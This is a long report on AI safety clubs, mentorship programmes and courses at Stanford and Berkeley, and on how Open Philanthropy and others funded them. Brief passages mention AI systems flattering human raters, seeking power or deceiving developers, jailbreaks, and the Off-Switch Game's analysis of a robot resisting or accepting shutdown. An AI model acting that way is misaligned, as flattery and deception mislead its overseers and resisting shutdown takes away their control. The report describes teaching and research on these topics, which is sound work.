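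SPAR's ties to Berkeley and Stanford are now mainly historical. It is remote, and Berkeley students no longer have their applications read first. The organisers named Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT as universities that supplied mentors for spring 2026. Some mentors still have links to the two campuses. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of UC Berkeley offered two of the 137 projects SPAR listed for that round. Scher, who had helped bring the materials from Stanford to Berkeley, offered three on how countries could verify an AI agreement, as a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

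### What BASIS ran afterwards

Berkeley's club, BASIS, continued to offer its own research projects. For the five it ran in autumn 2024, BASIS screened the applications before passing some to mentors, who made the final choice. It planned to send each student's application to at most two mentors, and usually asked for at least eight to ten hours of work a week. The programme was more local than SPAR had become, and its aim was more modest. The organisers wanted to give students a taste of research and did not repeat the earlier language about producing counterfactual researchers.

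On its forum profile, the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative (BASIS) describes a community interested in "robust, interpretable, and safe machine learning systems". A student could read that as ordinary engineering, much as the Stanford Center for AI Safety uses the term "safety", and join without any view about human extinction. For its 2025 policy fellowship, BASIS added material from its leaders to the Harvard syllabus. The published version is a draft, so it shows what the group planned to teach.

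BASIS does not seem to have published a report on these later programmes like the one on spring 2023. Much less is known about what the club has done since then than about that semester, when it was new and overstretched.

### How MATS began at Stanford and left

MATS is older than either student club. Stanford's SERI announced it in December 2021 after a six-week trial. MATS then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and SERI used "theory" fairly strictly to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. SERI wanted to help people bridge the gap between finishing a reading group and getting a part-time or full-time job working on alignment. BASIS described the same gap a year and a half later.

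SERI recruited its first scholars from AGI Safety Fundamentals, as AI Safety Fundamentals was then called, rather than from Stanford's own classes. It asked the programme's discussion leaders to suggest promising participants, whom it then interviewed. It paid the scholars for ten hours of work a week. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Scholars worked through his reading list, then each explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. SERI planned to publish ten to fifteen of the results, and Hubinger would use them to decide who went on to two months of original research.

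The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that receives and administers grants for university projects, was involved in MATS from the beginning. Open Philanthropy gave the money for the first round to BERI to support its collaboration with SERI, and SERI thanked BERI for help with the finances. SERI therefore seems to have run the programme while BERI handled the money. Despite BERI's name, its involvement did not make MATS a UC Berkeley programme.

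By the second round, in summer 2022, the programme carried Stanford's name but was based in Berkeley. Participants would read online for four weeks, then do a two-week trial research sprint with a mentor. Those who did well would move to Berkeley for eight weeks of intensive research. SERI offered $6,000 for completing the first two stages and another $16,000 at the end, and paid for housing and office space.

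SERI believed that many people would learn alignment theory better by working one to one with a mentor than from a reading list alone. Mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so SERI would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. But it also thought that a large number of potential researchers had the talent and were held back by ordinary problems: they knew nobody in the field, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the risk. MATS could fix most of these problems by providing funding, office space and peers. Mukobi's diagnosis at Stanford was similar, but he responded by recruiting widely rather than selecting strictly as SERI did.

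In June 2023, Open Philanthropy still described the fourth round of MATS as a programme of Stanford's SERI, but in its November grants to BERI it named an organisation called AI Safety Support as the partner instead. By June 2024 BERI was no longer part of the arrangement either, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* (2024) describes a grant made directly to MATS as an organisation in its own right.

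The programme had also changed its name by then. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues called it "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and "formerly SERI MATS". With the ampersand, the name also covered people who ran experiments. About a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

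By that point, MATS's mentors came from many organisations and most of its scholars worked in an office in Berkeley, so little about the programme was specific to Stanford. Only about 30% of the 2023 scholars were students, and 88% already had a bachelor's degree. A member of either campus club would therefore be more likely to do SPAR during term and apply to MATS after graduating.

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's round would have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, in Berkeley and London. The summer 2023 round had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, so the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of participants. That should have eased the shortage that worried SERI, although some mentors now share projects. MATS also moved to three rounds a year in 2026. It sometimes supports mentors at UC Berkeley but is formally independent of the university.

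### How the programmes judge their own results

Rocket and colleagues published far more about selection than BASIS had. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants, or 15%, and 60 went on to the main research phase. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%, and the mentor who accepted nobody had found no applicant good enough. A programme is well placed to know these facts, and there is little reason to doubt them.

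MATS followed the usual order of reading first and research second, arranging four discussion sessions on a general alignment course before the research began. The retrospective also reports that about a quarter of the scholars went to none of them, and only around 15% went to all four. Rocket and colleagues thought this was probably because many mentors had set their own readings, and some had told scholars to give the course a low priority. A broad curriculum may matter less once somebody has a supervisor and a project.

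Scholars gave an average of 8.9 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend MATS. They valued the programme's coaching service at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few high valuations had pulled the average up. At the end of the summer, 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

The most important question is what the scholars would have done without MATS, and Rocket and colleagues had only the scholars' own guesses. Scholars could choose more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research that summer, 46% that they might have studied independently and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company. Many seem to have been committed to research already, and MATS gave them better conditions for it. One scholar, however, would have been supporting capabilities research.

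Only 17 of the 60 scholars answered an optional question about how usefully they would have spent the summer without MATS. Nine said somewhat less usefully, and eight said much less usefully. They were not neutral judges, since they had just spent a funded summer with a mentor. Rocket and colleagues said that it was too early to assess the effect on careers.

Kairos tried a different method in 2026. It had an AI agent search for past participants in full-time safety jobs, checked the results by hand and found around 80 people across all its programmes. It concluded that a large fraction of them had moved into this work mainly because of Kairos, based on surveys before and after the programmes and on many of them having had no contact with any other programme. It acknowledged in a footnote that it was less sure of this than of the jobs themselves.

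## What the reading groups and credit courses taught

The reading groups concentrated mostly on extinction, and CS120, Stanford's introductory course, mostly on the faults of present systems. Other courses don't follow this split between student-led and regular university teaching. Stanford has also had an engineering course entirely about future superintelligence, while its class on human extinction gave AI only two of 19 lectures.

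### A week in a reading group

AI Safety Fundamentals takes about five hours a week for eight weeks. Each week, participants read for 3.5 hours and then spend 1.5 hours in a facilitated group discussion, according to the online guide *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*. An OpenAI employee developed the curriculum, the Anchorage Daily News reported. BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the programme, has a version called the *Alignment Course*. It invites participants to evaluate and debate the ideas, meet other people who want to reduce the risks, and look for their own next steps. The course is therefore partly a careers programme, which suits clubs that want to bring people into the field.

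Campus groups adapt the format. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) begins with self-paced lessons on machine learning, including backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal values to reduce its errors. Participants then study what drives AI progress and how people forecast when AI systems will match human abilities in general.

The next two units cover alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training target that matches what the developers want. For example, if they reward a chatbot for answers that human raters like, it may learn to flatter the raters. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the system to adopt the chosen target as its goal, since a different goal might produce equally good scores during training. The course also covers technical safety methods, policy and the ways AI could cause serious harm.

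In this order, the later weeks depend heavily on the earlier ones. A student who is still not convinced that AI will become much more capable may see little point in spending a month on how to control it.

The workload varies between campuses. MIT's group assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. Harvard's Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship holds two-hour meetings, often about research papers, with lunch or dinner. It has had more than a hundred applicants each semester and accepted about half. A separate fellowship covers governance.

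Mukobi's planned groups of eight at Stanford followed the same basic model. Student facilitators make it easy to run many groups at once, but some may have first studied the material only a term or two before the people they are teaching. If a member raises a hard technical objection, the group may have nobody who can answer it.

BASIS planned a much lighter start for its policy fellowship in autumn 2025. The first meeting, on what AI safety and AI security mean, required no reading. For the second, BASIS assigned 12.5 minutes of a video on neural networks and three short pieces. One explained the "AI triad" of computing power, data and algorithms, another illustrated the progress of deep learning, and the third argued that this progress was unlikely to slow down. By the club's estimates, this work would take just under an hour, a little more than a quarter of the weekly reading time in AI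 Safety Fundamentals.

The following week was about risks. BASIS picked two extracts from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which cover malicious uses such as bioterrorism and AI systems that seek power or deceive people. It added part of a paper on the harms of increasingly autonomous algorithms, which Alan Chan and colleagues had presented at a conference on fairness and accountability. The three readings would take about half an hour.

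The readings for the opening weeks also included two longer works without time estimates. One was the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an expert review that records a good deal of disagreement about the most extreme risks. It was the closest thing to a dissenting view in those weeks. The readings included an article on why progress would probably continue, but none on why it might stall.

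### The courses that students taught

Stanford's student-led seminar of 2022-23 is the hardest course to assess because much more is known about how Mukobi advertised it than about what he and the other organisers taught. It probably resembled the club's own "Intro to AI Alignment" syllabus, since the same group was responsible for both. If so, students could earn university credit for studying much the same material as members of a reading group.

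BASIS excused SPAR participants from its DeCal if they had already covered the equivalent of AI Safety Fundamentals, so the DeCal was probably a similar introduction. BASIS does not seem to have published its reading list from that spring.

The requirement also changed the order of the club's funnel, because newcomers took the DeCal and SPAR in the same semester and started their research while still learning why people in the field considered it important. An experienced machine learning student could probably manage this, since a mentor could explain the immediate problem, but would have found it harder to judge whether the project was worth doing.

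The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative's profile lists a DeCal without a date, and the course may no longer run. Berkeley AI Risk's for-credit reading group covered only interpretability. Stanford's teachers have put far more detail about their courses online, so most of what follows is about those courses.

### The class on human extinction

Luby and Edwards expected about 40 students when they first taught Preventing Human Extinction in 2019, but almost 100 came, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). The class moved to Zoom the following spring. Stanford University's syllabus for that year has 19 lectures, including two each on pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI. The other 11 covered how to think about such threats and what people could do about them.

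Luby taught both AI lectures. The first went from the risks of existing, narrow systems to the prospects for superintelligence, but students read about more immediate problems, in one article on autonomous weapons and another on whether China's AI ambitions threatened democracy. For the second lecture, they read parts of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, which opens with a story about a company whose secret AI helps it take over the world. Luby also planned to cover common myths about superintelligence and people's limited opportunity to learn from their mistakes with it.

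A recurring subject was why people find it hard to take extinction seriously. One reason is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Luby told Stanford News that academic papers do little to help anyone imagine a nuclear winter, so he and Edwards also assigned fiction, including stories by Ray Bradbury and Margaret Atwood. They warned students against looking for a single heroic solution, and called the alternative, a combination of many partial measures, "silver buckshot".

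The class left room for doubt about its premise. Its first outside reading was a chapter by James Hughes on how old habits of apocalyptic thinking affect people's responses to real threats. In the eighth week, Luby asked whether anyone should try to prevent human extinction, and whether it mattered if humanity ended sooner rather than later. One of the four readings for that lecture was Jason Matheny's 2007 case for reducing extinction risk, which relies partly on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. This is close to the main argument for longtermism.

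Students attended the same lectures, but how much AI they studied depended mostly on the catastrophe they chose to write about. A term-long written project counted for 60% of the grade. Students compiled an annotated bibliography, wrote an essay on how their catastrophe might happen and what made it hard to prevent, and then outlined and wrote a final paper. The Stanford Daily described one student who worked on misaligned AI and another who worked on a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

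The Anchorage Daily News reported that by July 2023, Luby had reordered his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent. The class is now COLLEGE 107 and is scheduled for spring 2027. Stanford's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* names only Luby as instructor, although the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative still listed Edwards alongside him in April 2026.

The class also led to a concentration within Stanford's degree in science, technology and society. Students who choose it take at least 12 courses on large-scale catastrophes. Uncontrolled AI is one possible subject, along with famine, genocide, earthquakes and asteroid impacts.

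### CS120, Introduction to AI Safety

Besides Luby and Edwards, Lamparth's advisers included Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, according to Stanford University. Lamparth worked in Barrett's research group, and students could approach Barrett with concerns about the class.

Stanford (2024) lists 19 sessions for the autumn of that year, 13 of them with Lamparth:

| Weeks | Lamparth's sessions | Guest sessions |
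|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | What "safe AI" means; an optional recap of machine learning; rewards and human preferences (two sessions); the effects of training data | Efficient ways to align and evaluate language models |
| 4–6 | Robustness against attacks; what AI safety needs today, "beyond the hype"; how to examine a model's inner workings | Decisions in safety-critical settings; AI ethics and conflicting values; validation of AI systems |
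| 7–9 | How to explain a model without access to its inner workings; the trouble with treating AI as human; what intelligence is and whether it "wants" anything | Technical AI governance; one speaker still to be announced |
| 11 | How to attribute model behaviour at scale; how to supervise advanced AI | None |

None of the titles mentions extinction or catastrophe. The lecture on what intelligence wants and the last one, on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check), came closest. Lamparth promised some discussion of future risks but said the course would deal mainly with current methods and their limitations. In 2025 he replaced the lecture on intelligence with a recording and made attendance optional.

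The 2025 course also had closer ties to the AI industry. Stanford University lists two speakers from OpenAI on AI and mental health, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety training. Deb Raji of UC Berkeley, known for auditing commercial algorithms, had a session in November.

For the final project, students could run an experiment, review a body of research or write policy recommendations. They also reviewed two other projects, and these reviews counted for a tenth of the grade in 2024 and a twelfth in 2025. The projects and weekly quizzes let Lamparth check whether students understood the material, which a reading group facilitator can only guess from the discussion. The quizzes tested how well students understood the lectures and readings, so a student who believed that worries about AI were exaggerated could presumably still do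 very well.

In both years the teachers wrote that white men in high-income countries had produced much of the recent writing on existential risk, especially on longtermism. They said they had "intentionally pulled work from a broader range of scholars," and they asked students to consider how each author's social and political position might affect the argument.

At least one reading gave this some substance. *your ai safety focus is downstream of your agi timeline*, a post by a blogger who was working through the course independently, describes the first week's reading, a 2021 paper by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz. They argue that AI safety should learn from sociological studies of complex technology and that the field relies too heavily on technical solutions. Students who started there read a criticism of much AI safety research before they had learned its methods. The statement itself was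 only about who the authors were, and a teacher could follow it without assigning anyone who thought the risks were overstated.

### Stanford's other courses

Lamparth also taught an introduction to AI governance, STS 14, with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student who had helped lead work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Sanmi Koyejo and Edwards were secondary instructors. Stanford lists ten weekly lectures for winter 2025, on subjects such as copyright in training data, open and closed models, and regulation in the United States, the European Union and China. One was a case study of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had alarmed American investors days earlier. Another covered how AI systems favour Western values and neglect other perspectives.

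Reuel and Lamparth scheduled existential risk for the last lecture, where they planned to examine the arguments for and against it. They also planned to cover artificial general intelligence, technical progress and the future of regulation that day, which would have left little time for each topic. Students could write eight two-page papers during the term or one long paper at the end. If they did both, the better grade counted.

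*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an autumn 2025 course for law students, computer scientists and others, gave more prominence to disagreement about the future of AI. Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025) assigned 132 pages for the first class, including *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. "AI as Normal Technology", also assigned, argues that AI will change society more gradually, as earlier technologies did. Students also read Helen Toner's essay on the unresolved debates between such views. The optional readings included Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress and a warning about extreme risks by Yoshua Bengio and others.

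The teachers then covered the history of technology regulation, the technical basics, algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and privacy. Students outside the law school wrote a philosophy paper and a group policy memo, and designed a test for a capability of an AI model. The test could be about deception or fairness, for example, so the assignment could suit both students worried about an AI takeover and those worried about unequal treatment.

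Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* was much narrower. It was for students who had already taken graduate-level machine learning, and it dealt only with AI far more capable than people in practically every domain. It excluded bias, misinformation, deliberate misuse and the organisation of society after superintelligence. The teachers asked why some people consider the risks overhyped, but their main aim was to express the alignment problem in mathematics.

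*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), one of the papers they drew on, is a good example of this approach. Stuart Russell, who later became BASIS's faculty adviser, was one of its authors. In the basic version, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know. The expected values are:

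- act at once: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

The third value follows because a person who knows what they want will allow the action only if U is positive. It can never be lower than the other two. Suppose U is 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the person control the off switch. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain about U, and deferring can be the worse option if the person often chooses badly.

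In *How to make a moral agent*, the philosophers Moore and Gottlieb (2026) planned most of their spring course around moral philosophy, the evolution of cooperation, consciousness and tests of moral judgement in language models. Alignment took up two of the 16 sessions that came before project work and presentations. For the first, students read Paul Christiano's definition of AI alignment and an account of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. For the second, they read work by researchers who would replace alignment with a standard of socially appropriate behaviour.

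The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative also lists a spring course by Anna Ferl on AI, agency and political power. Lamparth's spring introduction, STS 10, carries three units and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A student with no technical background could take either of these or Preventing Human Extinction, and would get a very different idea of what the problem with AI is depending on which they chose.

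### Catastrophe, present harms and dissent

The topics and readings give a rough idea of how each course divided its time:

| Course | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Dissenting views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fundamentals at MIT, 2026 | The main subject | No unit of their own among the published topics | Mostly left to discussion |
| BASIS policy fellowship, 2025, first two weeks of reading | Most of the second week | Part of one paper | An expert review that records disagreement |
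| Preventing Human Extinction, 2020 | Eight of 19 lectures, two of them on AI | Weapons and authoritarian uses of AI, in the readings for one lecture | One lecture on whether to prevent extinction |
| CS120, 2024 | Two of 19 sessions came close | Most of the technical sessions | A critique of technical safety research in the first week |
| Introduction to AI Governance, 2025 | Part of the last of ten lectures | Most lectures | Arguments against existential risk in the last lecture |
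| Governing Artificial Intelligence, 2025 | Part of the first class | Classes on discrimination, disinformation and privacy | Opposing forecasts in the first class |
| Aligning Superintelligence | The whole course | Excluded | An opening question |

The division between catastrophe and present harm is less clear than it appears in the table. A lecture on jailbreaks applies to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as well as to one that helps someone build a biological weapon. Interpretability might reveal racial bias in a model or a plan to deceive its developers. The teacher's examples would show which problem students had in mind, but few of them appear in a syllabus.

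The courses and reading groups differed more clearly in how they handled dissent. Persily and his colleagues required everyone in their course to read a serious case against the idea that AI will soon transform the world. In a reading group, members can raise that case themselves, and BlueDot Impact encourages them to debate. But Mukobi expected many members to leave, mostly after deciding that the work wasn't for them. If the most sceptical members were among them, the later discussions would have been mainly between people who already agreed. A sceptic in a credit course has a reason to stay, because leaving early means losing the credit.

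Neither the clubs nor the universities seem to have published a survey of what students believed before and after these courses, and a reading list is a poor substitute. The readings for the first AI lecture in Preventing Human Extinction were close to Edwards's concerns, but not to those of the students who had surprised him by worrying more about superintelligence. Vinjai Vale, who took the class in his first year, told Stanford News that it had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI, though only about a tenth of the lectures in the 2020 version were on that subject.

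## Who paid, and the ties to effective altruism

Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of the outside money on record for these programmes, and it began giving before either student club existed. In December 2019 it recommended $250,000 to Stanford University so that Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards could add student research and a speaker series to their work on the extinction class. A grant of $1.5 million over two years followed in January 2021, the date given in Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. According to Open Philanthropy, the two teachers planned to spend it on student fellowships, research, career development, more speakers and support for faculty.

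Open Philanthropy had made only its first grant for SERI when the programme opened in May 2020. The larger grant came later and expanded the programme. The Washington Post investigation in the Anchorage Daily News described the grants, more than $1.5 million in all, as money to launch SERI, which doesn't quite fit those dates.

### The grants

SERI's summer research fellowships had separate funding. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, lists $210,000 for stipends in March 2021, enough for 28 students if the stipend was still $7,500, as in SERI's first summer. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists another $400,000 in June 2022.

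MATS soon cost far more. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.67 million for its fourth round. Most of it went to AI Safety Support, which became a partner in the programme, and the rest was a Good Ventures grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | Student education on catastrophic risks | $250,000 | Open Philanthropy |
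| January 2021 | SERI | The same, over two years | $1,500,000 | Good Ventures |
| March 2021 | BERI | SERI summer fellowships | $210,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| November 2021 | BERI | MATS, first round | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | BERI | MATS, second round | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | BERI | SERI summer fellowships | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | BERI | MATS, third round | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
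| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | MATS, fourth round | $1,240,840 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2023 | BERI | MATS, fourth round | $428,942 | Good Ventures |
| No date given, after January 2021 | SERI | General support | $630,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| No date given | UC Berkeley | BASIS | $227,000 | Good Ventures |

These are the amounts Open Philanthropy recommended, which may differ from what the programmes spent. In January 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy revised its figure for the second MATS round.

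The first three MATS rounds received $3.25 million, about 14 times the BASIS grant. The ratio is probably higher, because Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* describes what looks like an additional grant for the third round. But MATS had to pay for stipends, housing and offices. The fourth round had 60 scholars in its main phase, so Open Philanthropy's contribution was about $28,000 per scholar. At that price, the BASIS grant would have funded about eight scholars.

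$227,000 is a lot of money for a student society. At the $7,500 a year that Aaron Gertler gave as a typical budget, it would last about 30 years. BASIS must have planned to spend it on more than food and books, perhaps on paid staff or several years of research projects, but the one-sentence description of the grant doesn't include those details.

The wording of the BASIS entry suggests that the grant probably dates from 2024 or 2025. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy filed similar grants under "growing and empowering the community" of people who work on catastrophic risk, and it still used that phrase on a page it updated in April 2024. The BASIS entry uses a newer label, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and the name Open Philanthropy, which the organization gave up in late 2025. A date of 2024 or 2025 would also fit with BASIS having had no money for its first round of SPAR in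 spring 2023.

SAIA's funding is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to SERI, both in the table, and neither listing mentions the club. Some of SAIA's organisers may have received money through the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people to run student groups. Open Philanthropy said the fellowship's total was about $5.9 million from 2022 to April 2024, across more than 100 places, including Stanford, Stanford Law School and UC Berkeley. An even split would give each place roughly $50,000. There is no breakdown by club, so the money at Stanford could have gone to SAIA, Stanford EA or both. The Post counted the club that SERI sponsored among the dozens that Open Philanthropy had helped.

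The effective altruism grants that can be traced to courses at Berkeley are small. In February 2015 Good Ventures gave $10,000 for a student-taught course on altruism, a DeCal like the one BASIS later taught. The grant went to the student association, and the students on the course gave the money to charities they chose, according to Open Philanthropy's *ASUC* (2016). Open Philanthropy also lists $10,350 for an effective altruism economics course by Trevor Woolley. Berkeley's professional researchers received far more than its students. The same list includes nearly $12 million for the university's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

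The only other funder in the records is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given SERI $125,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum entry on SERI. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists two grants from July 2020, of about $69,000 and $56,000, without naming the funder. These also add up to about $125,000, so they are probably the same money.

### How money reaches a student club

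A donor can't easily give money to a club that isn't a legal entity. Open Philanthropy funded BASIS by paying the university, and did the same with its first grant to Luby and Edwards. This puts a large institution in charge of the accounts, but the student project must then follow its rules on hiring and spending.

BERI offers a way around some of those rules. It can act as a fiscal sponsor, which means it holds money for a group with no legal entity and pays the group's bills. BERI also runs a university collaboration programme, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes its services as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels. Open Philanthropy gave that programme $70,000 in October 2023 to take on more groups.

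This became the main funding route for Stanford's programmes. BERI received about $4.3 million for the summer fellowships and MATS, while $2.4 million went directly to Stanford or SERI. Someone who looked up only the grants to Stanford would therefore miss most of the money.

Open Philanthropy also paid organisers personally. Under the University Organizer Fellowship, it usually sent each person a lump sum. It stressed that recipients were neither its employees nor its contractors, and they had to handle the tax themselves. At one point, its payments to full-time organisers in the United States included $10,000 for health insurance and $4,050 to cover the tax on it.

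### What student organisers earned

The Post reported that undergraduate leaders could be paid up to $80,000 a year, that health insurance could add $14,500, and that a group could get up to $100,000 a year for its expenses. The fellowship's own terms were less generous to most students.

Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, prorated for part-time work. It put the insurance money, which was only for full-time organisers, at $14,050. Group expenses commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000. The Post's $100,000 figure may have been an upper limit or come from an earlier version of the terms.

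Most grants went to people who organised for 15 hours a week or less. At the full-time rates, 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would pay a student about $10,000 to $17,000. Even that is unusual, since students normally run clubs unpaid.

Open Philanthropy later quoted undergraduates an hourly equivalent of $21 to $27. The earlier salaries come to about $22 to $38 an hour over a 40-hour week, so the top rate had fallen by almost a third. Even at the later rates, paying the four organisers in Gabriel Mukobi's plan for ten hours a week each would have cost $25,000 to $32,000 over a 30-week academic year, by far the largest item in the club's budget.

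Bergal and Claire Zabel, two Open Philanthropy staff members who introduced the fellowship in August 2022, made the case for such spending. Zabel had also investigated the first two Stanford education grants. She believed that student groups had steered many people towards the work the funder valued most, and that some groups did this much better than others. She was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a very strong group, rather than a median one, five percentage points more likely.

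For a student who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise costs $6,750. Dividing that by 5% shows that a strong group has to be worth at least $135,000 a year more than a median one to justify the raise. Zabel didn't publish that figure or the funder's own estimates, which she described as rough and partly sensitive. Still, the example gives some idea of how highly Open Philanthropy valued a few extra recruits.

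Zabel also thought students would find it less strange for an AI safety club to pay its organisers than for an effective altruism club to. People associate AI with well-paid technology jobs, and an AI safety club does not imply that its spending is the best use of money. She preferred explaining unconventional choices to avoiding them for fear of disapproval.

Two years later, in response to some of that disapproval, Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate organisers of AI safety and effective altruism clubs, accepting no applications after December 31, 2024. In its surveys, organisers said that stipends had increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours, and a few said they could not have organised without one. But they also said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers avoided mentioning them.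 Open Philanthropy called the decision difficult and said that its view of student groups had not changed.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether this was sensible. One argued that a funder wastes money when it gives up cost-effective grants to look frugal, and that organisers would now have a more awkward story to tell newcomers. Another replied that stipends could weaken a club's appeal to altruism, which was the point of having the club. A third asked for an exception for students in financial need, because those with family money can better afford to volunteer. Kairos's later terms include no such exception. If organising helps people get AI safety jobs, as it seems to have helped Mukobi, students who can afford to work unpaid have an advantage in getting them.

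### The move to Kairos

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme and passed most funding for AI safety clubs to Kairos. Open Philanthropy thought Kairos could support organisers more actively than it had itself. Kairos combined the money with its existing mentorship scheme to create the Pathfinder Fellowship.

A new group starts with $500. Its organisers then draft a budget with a mentor's help, and Kairos funds them at about the same level as before. BERI holds the money for clubs without a legal entity, and organisers spend it with a card that has a fixed limit. Kairos expected this to simplify their taxes and make spending easier to track. It also reduces the risk of a student leaving with the club's budget in a personal bank account.

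Undergraduates can now get mentorship and money for group expenses, but no pay. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, eligible expenses include computing, speaker events and pizza. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend. Open Philanthropy had kept that option because it found paying graduate students less unusual and thought their time was generally worth more. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) gave the same terms for the round that closed in July 2026.

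Organisers who have already been through the fellowship can skip the mentoring. They submit a budget for a semester or a year and receive a decision within a month, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*. This route might suit BASIS and SAIA, which are both old enough to have experienced organisers, but when those organisers graduate, new leaders could need the full fellowship. Neither club appears to have published its current funding.

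The handover put Kairos in charge of choosing clubs, but much of its money came from the same source. Good Ventures lists $886,285 from Open Philanthropy for Kairos's work with AI safety groups, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* lists another $195,000 for general support in June 2025, the month before the handover. Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students who could found clubs elsewhere and tries to persuade them to do so, because only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group. The initiative's staff or volunteers may also do some of the organising while a group gets started. It describes BASIS as one of the field's strongest sources of talent, but it has an interest in promoting such groups.

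### What the money could influence

Grant records are good evidence of who paid whom and, broadly, for what. They don't show that Open Philanthropy chose a reading, approved a speaker or told a student what to believe. Critics have accused donors of steering the whole field, but these records aren't enough to support that claim.

Not all of SERI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about AI. Edwards and Luby received the Stanford education grants, yet in 2023 Edwards told the Post that AI would not take over all the computers it needed to end humanity, because too many people were involved in running them. He expected that to remain true for 20 or 30 years, and he still considered climate change a bigger threat.

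The funder had more influence over who ran student groups. By August 2022 it had offered fellowships to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly, or 60%. Bergal wanted organisers who were open-minded, cared about the truth and understood their subject, and worried that ambitious ones with a weak grasp of the ideas would put good students off. She advised organisers to keep a small core of members who had serious discussions and to focus less on recruiting. Mukobi planned to recruit far more widely at Stanford, so his club did not simply follow the funder's preferences.

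Zabel spoke more openly about shared beliefs. She said she would support anyone whose work looked useful, even if they did it for the money, but she expected people who shared her goals to stay focused and not leave for a better offer. A student who thought the danger of AI was exaggerated could run a good debating club about it, but would probably have struggled to get this fellowship. Choosing fellows this way can affect what a club discusses even if no one gives it instructions.

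Open Philanthropy also supports BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the most common syllabus, AI Safety Fundamentals. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $25.6 million for BlueDot in June 2025, more than 100 times the BASIS grant. It was for general support, which the recipient can normally spend as it chooses. Many clubs had adopted the syllabus years earlier, and they had a practical reason to, since it saved organisers from writing their own. The money helps keep the syllabus available, which may affect what students read more than any grant to a particular club.

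### How far the clubs still depend on effective altruism

SAIA clearly had ties to effective altruism from its founding, since Mukobi led it and Stanford EA at the same time. There is no record of a comparable overlap between the founders of BASIS and Berkeley's effective altruism group.

The early funding also came from within the effective altruism movement. Zabel wrote that the organiser fellowship drew on Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, which paid for work motivated by the importance of the far future. She nevertheless wanted to fund clubs that left that philosophy out. She argued that most people already think human extinction would be terrible, and that someone who became worried about AI without first being involved in effective altruism would be unlikely to see the movement as the best way to recruit others. Mukobi left effective altruism out of his emails for much the same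 reason.

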